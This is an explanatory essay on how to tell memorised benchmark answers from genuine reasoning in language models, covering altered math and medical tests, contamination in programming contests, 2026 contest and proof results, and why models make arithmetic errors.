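The paper is well known for claiming that accuracy falls when only the numbers change, but the strongest models show little sign of this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and o1-preview's 3-point drop is within the margin of error, since a score of 96% on 100 questions is uncertain by about plus or minus 4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the original problems as exact. In an appendix, they accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

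The effect of irrelevant facts is far too large to be chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Some models did no better even when shown eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra fact.

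The model seems to be using a shortcut. School problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so using every number usually works. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the error, because a model that had only memorised GSM8K would already have failed when the numbers changed.

Children learn this shortcut too, and some of the altered problems encourage it. In one, the solver must work out how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins, and is told that the buyers plan to give away three loaves and two muffins. A reasonable person might wonder whether the donated items should count. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused if the names changed, but they didn't test children on changed names or irrelevant facts.

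### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Changing the rule is a bigger alteration than changing the numbers. People normally count in base 10, where the digits run from 0 to 9. In base 9 they run from 0 to 8, so the number after 8 is 10. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) uses the example of 75 + 48:

1. Add the last digits: 5 + 8 is thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. Write 4 and carry 1.
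2. Add the next digits and the carry: 7 + 4 + 1 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over. Write 13.
3. The answer is 134. In base 10 it would be 123.

Addition in base 9 uses the method children learn for base 10, except that they would carry at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned the general rule for carrying should be able to adapt, while one that has only memorized many base-10 sums may give the base-10 answer.

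Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), gave language models a range of such tasks and found that the models did consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. To check that a model had understood the rule, they also asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes after 11A in base 11, where A stands for ten (the answer is 120). A model that can count in base 11 but gets sums wrong has understood the instruction but failed to apply it when adding.

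These results are evidence against full mastery, but they don't suggest that the models had memorised individual sums. The models may have learned a procedure that works mainly on familiar cases, like GPT-4's skill with the common shift cipher. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, at least at first, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't distinguish models from people.

### When the right option disappears

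In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models answered the original and altered versions of those 68, writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Original right | Altered right | Drop in percentage points |
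|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

These results are easy to misquote because the paper's text describes the drops in correct answers as numbers of wrong answers. It says that DeepSeek-R1 got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, but the model's correct answers fell by 6, from 63 on the original questions to 57 on the altered ones, so it got 11 altered questions wrong. The text also mixes up the figures for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* gives the drops correctly.

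Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered version is a different task, because a candidate has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong rather than just find the best one. If a question asks for the best next step and that step is missing, the second best can look acceptable. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, so this may be a common problem. The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know how much doctors' scores would have dropped.

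The alteration is also a poor test of memory. The new option takes the place of the old one, so a model that remembers "the answer is C" would still be right. A model that remembers the missing answer itself could infer that none of the others is correct. The test mainly measures whether a model will reject a list of plausible options, which is useful to know about a medical assistant.

### How to read a drop

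Suppose that a model falls from 90% to 80% when researchers alter a four-option test, and that the alteration does defeat memory. As a simplification, say that the model solves a share s of the questions, remembers the answers to a further share m, and guesses the rest with a 25% chance of being right:

original score = s + m + 0.25 × (1 − s − m)

altered score = s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

An altered score of 80% gives s = 73%. Subtracting the second line from the first gives a drop of 0.75 × m, so m is about 13%. The model solves nearly three-quarters of the questions and remembers the answers to about an eighth. The drop from 90% to 80% counts against both extreme views, because a model that had only remembered answers would have fallen to 25%, and one that had mastered the subject would not have fallen at all.

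The 13% is an upper limit on the effect of memorisation if the alteration also made the questions harder. Separating memorisation from difficulty requires a comparison group that can't have memorised the originals, such as the people who solved old and new problems for Zhang and colleagues.

The sample is also small. A score of 84% on 68 questions is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Asking both versions of the same questions makes the estimate of the drop somewhat more precise, but Bedi and colleagues still give a range of 3 to 19 points for DeepSeek-R1. That range is only rough, since its limits are multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68 and may come from an earlier set of questions. The small sample doesn't cast doubt on the drops of over 25 points, but it does make the ranking of models with similar drops unreliable.

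### Polish medical examinations

Lasik and colleagues applied several alterations on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has over 38,000 questions from Polish medical examinations, some of them in English versions, and they could alter 68% of these. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones, in four ways:

- **Several statements.** The original lists numbered statements and offers combinations such as "1 and 2". The altered version has no combinations, so the model must name every true statement.
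- **Several answers.** The researchers removed options such as "A and B are correct", and the model must select every correct option.
- **No correct option.** "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right answer.
- **Open questions.** The model gets no options at all.

On the first three alterations, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28 points in English and 31 in Polish. Across all the examinations it averaged 77% on the original questions and 47% on the altered ones. The researchers found little evidence of contamination, so they attribute the drops to the multiple-choice format, which lets a model eliminate options and guess.

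That is probably right, but some of the alterations would lower anyone's score. A single misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong, as with Rao and colleagues' questions about differential diagnosis. The combinations in the original would have helped a candidate notice some of these mistakes. The researchers didn't give the altered questions to doctors or medical students for comparison.

Llama 3.3 70B's scores show how much the test conditions matter. On the original questions, it got 81% in Bedi and colleagues' study and 83% in Lasik and colleagues' study, which used the English version of the Polish graduates' examination. With the correct option missing, it got 43% in the first study and only 14% in the second. The studies used different questions and instructions. Bedi and colleagues asked for written reasoning, while Lasik and colleagues told the models to give only the answer.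 Lasik and colleagues also used automatic text filters to choose suitable questions, so some altered questions may have had a defensible answer among the remaining options.

One small medical model, MediPhi, even improved when the right option was removed, rising from 33% to 61% on the Polish version of the same examination. The researchers found that it simply tended to choose "None of the answers is correct". On the English version, its score fell from 63% to 20%.

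Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63% on the open questions, which another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked. In a sample of 743 answers from other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270 while medical experts accepted 220, so the scores on the open questions may be somewhat too high.

### Drops in newer models

By early 2025, models that write out long reasoning were already losing fewer points when questions were changed. Irrelevant facts lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and o1-preview's by 19, and the missing option lowered GPT-4o's by 37 and DeepSeek-R1's by only 9. The large drops in the 2026 Polish study don't contradict this, because its models had to answer without written reasoning and it left out the leading commercial models.

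Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested newer commercial models. Rewording alone had little effect on tax cases that needed no calculation, and none of the twelve models lost more than 3 points. The researchers then changed the figures in the cases, in the tax rules, or in both. In one task the models judged whether a statement about someone's tax was true, and in the other they calculated the exact amount of tax.

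| Model | True or false: original | Case changed | Rules changed | Both changed | Exact tax: original | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 80% | 81% | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 73% | 80% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 86% | 84% | 75% | 81% | 73% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had substantially inflated the original scores. The true-or-false results seem to support this, since GPT-5 lost 25 points when both the case and the rules changed. But GPT-4o now scores highest of the three on that task even though it can rarely calculate the tax, so the scores must depend on something other than calculation. In the versions with changed cases, the false statements were also only 1% to 5% away from the correct amount, so they may have been harder to reject than the original ones.

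The exact amounts are a better guide, because a model can hardly guess them. On about 100 cases, GPT-5's score for exact amounts fell by 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 8, and drops of that size are close to what chance could produce. Neither model could have got nearly three-quarters of the new amounts right by remembering the old ones.

The researchers also had the models translate each case into a computer program, which applied a hand-written version of the tax rules. With this help, GPT-5 got 95% of the true-or-false questions right in all four versions. It could evidently understand cases with new figures, and most of its extra mistakes came from applying the rules and doing the sums by itself.

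## Do new programming contests and unsolved problems rule out remembered answers?

Altering an old question may also make it harder. A question written after a model's training ended avoids this problem, and its answer can't have been in the training data. Programming contests supply such questions all year round, and in 2026 AI systems beat the best human contestants on them. Those systems did not remember the answers, but it is less clear how much of their success came from the model itself, or how closely the new problems resembled old ones.

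### How a contest judges a program

A contest problem describes a task, gives a few examples, and limits input size and running time. Contestants submit a program, and the contest's software runs it on hidden tests.

One problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, gives two strings of 0s and 1s and asks for the smallest number of digits to flip in the shorter one so that it appears somewhere in the longer one. The obvious method is to slide the short string along the long one and count the mismatches at each position. With a million digits in one string and half a million in the other, that takes about 250 billion comparisons, and the time limit is three seconds. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the solution is to recast the count as a convolution, which a standard algorithm called the fast Fourier transform computes quickly. Hidden tests with large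 inputs therefore check whether a contestant had the right idea as well as whether the program works.

Professional-looking answers swayed the examiner in the case of the Polish legal judgments, but they can't do so under this kind of marking. A faulty program can still pass if the tests are weak.

The date of a contest matters because the secrecy is temporary. After a contest on Codeforces, the best-known contest site, anyone can read the contestants' programs and the hidden tests. A model trained a few months later may have seen them, so a problem is a reliable test only for models trained before the contest.

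### Before and after September 2021

GPT-4 was very bad at new contest problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts its Codeforces rating at 392, below the 5th percentile of contestants. These ratings work much as they do in chess, except that problems have ratings too. On the standard formula, the chance that a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d is:

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r) / 400))

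A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. The easiest Codeforces problems have a rating of 800, so a contestant rated 392 would solve about 9% of them.

OpenAI calculated GPT-4's rating from recent problems, but the model did much better on older ones. Horace He, a machine learning engineer, reported in March 2023 that it solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. GPT-4's training cutoff was September 2021. According to AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September of that year, and none published after 12 September. Given only the title of an old problem, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without internet access.

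Ten problems are a small sample, and later problems might just have been harder. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on over 8,000 Codeforces problems from before and after the training cutoff. They also counted how often each problem was mentioned in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. If popular problems were simply easier, the models would do better on them in both periods. GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count for problems from before the cutoff, and by zero for later ones.

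That effect is small, so it confirms that exposure helped but doesn't explain the whole collapse that He found. The evidence is more dramatic for Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles whose answers are single numbers. People solve them by writing programs, but the researchers asked the models for only the number. Neither model correctly answered any of the 73 puzzles published after the cutoff. Without running a program, a model has little chance of calculating such a number, so the models probably recalled most of the older answers they got right.

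GPT-4 did have some skill, though. On Codeforces problems published after its training cutoff, it still passed more tests on easy problems than on hard ones. A model that relied entirely on memory would have failed at every level of difficulty.

### Problems with dates attached

In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from three contest sites and labelled each with its date, so that anyone can test a model using only problems published after its training cutoff. If a developer doesn't publish a cutoff, they use the model's release date.

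Three models did sharply worse on newer problems from the site LeetCode. The drop began with problems published after August 2023 for a model from DeepSeek, after October 2023 for GPT-4o and after January 2024 for Codestral, a programming model from Mistral. If harder problems were the cause, all three models should have dropped at the same time.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) offers another kind of control by comparing common and rare programming languages. It reports that GPT-4o's success rate in Java, which is widely used, fell from 52.0% on problems from before its training cutoff to 32.8% on later ones. Its success rate in Haskell and OCaml, which are much rarer in training data, stayed about the same. This fits contamination better than it fits the later problems being harder. However, the model was already doing badly in the rare languages, so its success rate there had less room to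 drop.

Zheng and colleagues went further and copied problems while the contests were still running, before any solutions appeared. Their LiveCodeBench Pro had 584 problems by April 2025, and former olympiad medallists labelled each one by the kind of thinking it needs:

- **Knowledge.** The contestant needs to know a technique and write it correctly, as in the problem about the two strings.
- **Logic.** The contestant has to derive the solution carefully, one step at a time.
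- **Observation.** The solution depends on noticing something, after which the program is short. In one such game, two players take turns repainting a row of red and blue cells. A contestant who works out small cases by hand or by program may notice that the results repeat every 34 cells, and the rest is easy.

The best model without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Most models did much worse on game theory and other problems that depend on observation than on problems that call for known techniques. Zheng and colleagues concluded that good scores came largely from precise programming and tool use rather than superior reasoning.

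The score of zero on hard problems is weaker evidence against o4-mini-high than it seems, because those problems were rated above 3,000 and the model's overall rating was 2,116. By the formula above, a person with that rating would solve a problem rated 3,000 about 0.6% of the time. The model's uneven results across kinds of problem are better evidence, because human contestants were more consistent.

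Problems newer than a model's training data are becoming scarce. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models, which leaves only a few months of unseen problems. Some Chinese developers state no cutoff. Other developers add newer material late in training. The main data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its later training uses data up to May 2026. On Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led in September with 90.5%. The original LiveCodeBench problems are two or three years old, so their dates no longer rule out that a model saw them in training. The cleanest remaining test is a contest held after the developers have finished the model.

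### The contests of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI entered a system in the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which it also sponsored. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the match against the human finalists as an exhibition, with an extra 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the AI and came first. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, worth 8,300 points in total. The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the 12 human finalists solved problem C or E.

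OpenAI also won the heuristic final, in which contestants have two days to find the best solution they can to one open-ended problem. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the final ranking depends on inputs that the organisers did not use during the contest, which guards against programs tuned to the visible results. The organisers had chosen a problem that they hoped would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Przemysław Dębiak, who beat OpenAI's model to win the previous year, guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

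*China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (Global Times, 2026) reports that nearly 400 contestants took part in August's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and that the winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 out of 600. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that attempted the same problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 with the same hours, the same limit of 50 submissions per problem and no internet access, though it was not an official contestant.

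These results overturn much of what *LiveCodeBench Pro* reported. Dębiak describes the problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals as very heavy on thinking and fairly easy to program, which is close to how the medallists described the problems that models were bad at in 2025. About fourteen months later, the best system solved all five problems.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

NVIDIA's paper is useful because the researchers added the parts of their system one at a time. They started with Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model, and tested it on the six problems of the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3 points.

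| Nemotron 3 Nano on the 2025 problems | One attempt per problem | Best of 200 attempts | Five rounds with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contest training | 130 | 272 | – |
| After contest training | 291 | 461 | 468 |

The small model's score rose from 130 to 291 through practice. The researchers collected 22,000 old contest problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model that scored 332 by itself, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions. Training the small model to imitate these solutions raised its score to 280, and reinforcement learning added the last 11 points. A short run of reinforcement learning without the worked solutions raised the score by only about 19 points, so most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model.

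The ability is just as real, since human contestants also learn from other people's solutions. The improvement also carried over to other contests. On the 2025 ICPC finals problems, which the researchers had kept out of the contest training, the small model went from 17% to 51%. But those are also contest problems, and Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

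**Repeated attempts** can make a rare success look like a reliable skill. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and an 87% chance in 200. The table's scores for 200 attempts are also generous, because they count the best result on each part of a problem and ignore the limit of 50 submissions. Even so, the untrained model scored 272, less than the trained model scored with one attempt per problem, so more attempts alone did not make up for the missing practice.

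To stay within the contest's limit, the full system has to choose what to submit:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem.
2. Software groups similar programs together and picks ten that differ from one another.
3. The system submits those ten and receives a score for each part of the problem.
4. The model reads some of the earlier programs and their scores, then writes new ones.

Five such rounds use up the 50 submissions. The small model's score rose from 361 points after the first round to 468 after the last, and that of a much larger model, based on Nemotron 3 Ultra, rose from 344 to 502. In these runs, the system used the hidden test results to identify which programs were partly right, so the tests helped it find solutions as well as grading them. Human contestants get this feedback too, although no person could write 200 programs between submissions.

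Making that many attempts takes a lot of **computing power**. For the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA used the larger model and raised the last round to 1,000 programs per problem, for a maximum of 10,800 programs over the contest. If each took about as many tokens as on the 2025 problems, the system wrote roughly 900 million tokens in ten hours, on up to 760 of NVIDIA's newest chips. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison between systems that followed the same rules but had unequal resources. Winning doesn't always take this much computing. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, spent about $1,300 on computing when its agent beat 804 people in an earlier AtCoder heuristic contest.

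A single winning score also involves some luck. After the olympiad, the researchers ran their standard five-round method five more times on the 2026 problems. These runs averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The worst run would have finished just behind Xu.

The score of 535.4 therefore measures the ability of a system that combines a heavily practised model, a method for choosing among its programs and a large amount of hardware. It doesn't show whether the model alone is better than Xu. With one attempt per problem, the version of the larger model that NVIDIA prepared for the contest got about 317 points on the 2025 problems, well short of a gold medal. Human contestants, however, don't have to submit a first draft without testing it.

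Memory is not a serious rival explanation for any of these results. The base model of Nemotron 3 Ultra may have seen the 2025 olympiad problems, because its main training data ends after that contest, though the researchers removed the problems from the contest training. But the standard method averaged slightly higher on the 2026 problems, 522 against 502, perhaps with an improved version of the model. People also seem to have found the 2026 problems harder, since the score needed for gold fell from 438 to 361.

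### New problems, old ideas

A new problem can be solved with a known idea. The convolution trick for the two strings works for many other problems, and a contestant who has seen it before only needs to recognise that it applies. Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' success on knowledge problems to standard pieces of code that appear word for word in the training data.

A new contest problem is usually of a common kind, so a model that has never seen it could still solve it with a procedure that works only on familiar kinds of problem.

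The AtCoder final also counts against that explanation. The human finalists knew the standard techniques too, yet none of them solved problem C or E. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The system usually finished earlier contests in under an hour, but it needed about three hours for D and even longer for E. A system that only matched problems to stored solutions would probably find a match quickly or not at all. Dębiak thought that earlier AI systems behaved like that, but that this one had moved past it. A long search through combinations of known techniques could also take hours, but combining them in a way that twelve of the world's best programmers missed is a large part of what people mean by problem solving.

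The Sakana AI agent that won a heuristic contest found an algorithm that did better than the one the organisers had in mind, so it can't have succeeded merely by guessing the intended solution.

A stricter test would change the kind of problem. The organisers of the 2026 ICFP contest, a three-day event for programmers, did this because they didn't want an unattended AI agent to win. *I'm running a programming contest* (Royalty, 2026) describes the language they invented for it, in which programs are two-dimensional drawings. Little men execute the instructions by walking over them, and exchange data through pipes that the programmer draws. Nobody could have practised on old problems in that language. Comparing the same models on ordinary problems and on problems like these would show more about how far their skill carries over than another gold medal would.

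### Questions that nobody had answered

An unsolved problem seems to offer the best protection against remembered answers, because there is no answer to remember. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, produced by its system, that the pure version of quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used theories of this kind for decades without such a proof. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which concerns the smallest possible mass of the theory's particles, was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

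A computer checked the proof, which matters because AI systems are unreliable at checking each other's mathematics. Another NVIDIA system, which wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that it won a gold medal with 30 points out of 42. But on two of the six problems, the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven after two separate model-based checks had credited them. The researchers suspect that the checking models share a blind spot.

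In formal checking, a proof is written in a precise language, and a fairly simple program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The program rejects a proof with a gap, even if the argument is persuasive. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills result in November.

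So the proof is correct and new, but that doesn't establish that the system worked out everything in it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, write that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Mathematicians always build on earlier work, so this doesn't reduce the achievement to copying, but it does make the achievement harder to measure. If earlier papers had already nearly solved the problem, the remaining work was easier than the problem's fame suggests, and without proper credit an outsider can't easily tell how much the system added.

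Experimental science adds a further difficulty because researchers may already know an answer that hasn't been published. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

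This could have happened in at least three ways. The agents may have found the system independently, since the databases are public and two groups often make the same discovery. Information from the Copenhagen team's conversations may have reached the model or the people running the search. Or Anthropic's researchers may have steered the agents towards a promising place for reasons of their own. Anthropic denies the second possibility, and told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

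A search of the published literature can't distinguish between these three explanations, because it would find nothing in any of the three cases. A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would be much more informative. It would also help to repeat the search with agents that receive only the databases and a general instruction.

Unsolved problems have another weakness as tests. We learn little from a model's failure to prove a famous conjecture, because every mathematician who tried has failed too. Readers also hear about the problem that a system solved, but seldom about how many others it attempted. In a contest, the organisers fix the list of problems in advance, so everyone can count the failures.

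### From contests to ordinary work

Unlike most work, contest problems and formal proofs have answers that a computer can easily check. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of reliably graded attempts, and a system can discard thousands of bad attempts before anyone sees them. A contest problem also comes with everything the solver needs. A patient who describes half of the symptoms, like many of the people in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, has not fully stated the problem, and there is no hidden test for the advice.

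Familiarity still helps models in everyday programming. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites earlier research in which models given only the description of a fault could name the faulty file up to 76% of the time. For software outside the benchmark, they could do so at most 53% of the time. Part of the models' apparent skill at finding faults is thus knowledge of particular well-known programs, which would not help with a company's private software.

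The NVIDIA system's 535 points may therefore be a fair guide to what is possible at work for someone with good automatic tests and money for many attempts, but the 317 points are a closer guide for someone who asks once and can't check the reply.

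## Why do language models make mistakes in arithmetic?

There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so most of the products have probably never appeared in a model's training data. Models' accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, is lower for multiplication than for addition, and tends to be lowest in the middle digits of a product. Neither random guessing nor a perfectly reliable method would produce this pattern.

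The most likely explanation depends on the model. Small models that answer immediately have often never learned a method for long multiplication. Leading models that write out their reasoning seem to know a method but make mistakes while carrying it out.

### Longer numbers, more mistakes

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 in 2020 by putting a few solved examples in the prompt and asking for the next answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the model added two-digit numbers reliably but got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. In the table below, GPT-3's addition scores come from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). GPT-4's scores come from *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), in which Qiu, Li and colleagues gave the model 100 problems of each kind.

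| Digits in each number | GPT-3, addition | GPT-4, addition | GPT-4, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 100% | 43% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 99% | 13% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 100% | 5% |

GPT-4 had practically mastered addition at these lengths, but each extra digit cut its success at multiplication by about half or more.

Chatbots now often pass a large calculation to a calculator or a program, so a test of the model itself has to forbid this. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) told eight models not to use any tools. They set 500 problems per task, with numbers of up to about 15 significant digits, including decimals and negative numbers. They couldn't check whether the commercial models used tools on the companies' servers, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits. The scores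 for addition include subtraction.

| Model | Written reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 74.6% | 20.2% | 12 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 11,901 |

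Written reasoning helped far more with multiplication than with addition. GPT-5 used about 400 times as many tokens to raise its multiplication accuracy from 14% to 98%. Length alone doesn't guarantee correct answers, since Gemini wrote more than GPT-5 and still got most of its products wrong.

Even the wrong answers were usually close to the correct product. Kreitner and colleagues also scored how close each answer came, and GPT-5's score with minimal reasoning implies that its wrong answers had about the first three digits right, on average.

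Some newer models don't need written steps for arithmetic on numbers of moderate length. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports accuracy of 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on four-digit multiplication without written reasoning.

*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gave each model seven multiplications to attempt five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that one in May 2025, but the expected answer was wrong at the time because of rounding. The correct product may well be on the web, since the two numbers are so memorable.

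Models also make mistakes in addition when the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add pairs of random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 pairs at each length, and asked for only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini that could run programs did far better, but it still made mistakes when it didn't run one or when it miscopied the result.

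### One multiplication, column by column

The structure of multiplication explains much of this. Take 4,738 × 6,215 = 29,446,670. Each digit of the answer comes from adding certain products of single digits, plus whatever the column to its right carries over:

| Column | Products | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tens | 8×1 + 3×5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
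| Hundreds | 8×2 + 3×1 + 7×5 | 54 | 2 | 56 | 6 |
| Thousands | 8×6 + 3×2 + 7×1 + 4×5 | 81 | 5 | 86 | 6 |
| Ten thousands | 3×6 + 7×2 + 4×1 | 36 | 8 | 44 | 4 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×6 + 4×2 | 50 | 4 | 54 | 4 |
| Millions | 4×6 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 9 |
| Ten millions | – | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last digit of the answer depends only on 8 × 5. The thousands digit depends on four products that together use all eight digits of the question, plus a carry of 5 that itself depends on six of those digits. An addition column, by contrast, has only two digits to add and a carry of 0 or 1.

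The number of steps also grows faster in multiplication than in addition. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two nine-digit numbers requires 81, whereas addition gains only one column with each extra digit.

An estimate is usually enough to find the leading digits, although strictly they too depend on every digit of both numbers, because a carry can travel all the way to the left. Rounding to 4.7 × 6.2 gives 29.14, which is enough to get the 2 and the 9. This kind of estimate doesn't give the middle digits, so a model that is good at rough sizes and last digits can still get the middle ones wrong.

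*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives an example of models getting a digit right without a correct method. Two small Llama 2 models confidently predicted that 592 × 392, which is 232,064, starts with a 2. The paper expresses doubt that they used a multiplication algorithm, since they probably couldn't multiply such numbers in general. Knowing that 600 × 400 is 240,000 would be enough to predict the 2.

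### Writing the leading digit first

People do long multiplication from right to left, so each carry is ready when they need it. A language model that answers without writing out its working produces the digits from left to right. When it gets to the thousands digit of 29,446,670, it hasn't yet written the 6, 7 and 0 that follow, so it must compute the carry of 5 inside the network, using the same number of layers as for any other token.

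The order in which a model writes digits can matter even in addition. For example, 4,738 + 2,261 is 6,999, but 4,738 + 2,262 is 7,000. Adding one to the last digit of the question changes every digit of the answer, so the model has to account for the last digits before it writes the first.

Written reasoning removes this difficulty, because the model can start with the units and record each carry. It also reduces what the model has to learn. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the example of 4 × 23, which breaks down into 4 × 2, a multiplication by 10, 4 × 3 and an addition. A model that can do these steps and combine them can multiply numbers of a size it was never trained on. Without written steps, the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of digits, but with them it stays about the same.

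The way models group digits also makes arithmetic harder. GPT-4o and GPT-5 split a number into three-digit tokens from the left, leaving any remaining digits in a shorter token at the end, so 4738 becomes 473 and 8, and 6215 becomes 621 and 5. The token 473 stands for 4,730 here, but for 473 in a three-digit number and 47,300 in a five-digit one. When people write numbers with commas, they group the digits from the right, so the last group always holds hundreds, tens and units. The product of 4738 and 6215 is 29,446,670, so the model's first token has to be 294, and it must get all three digits right in one step.

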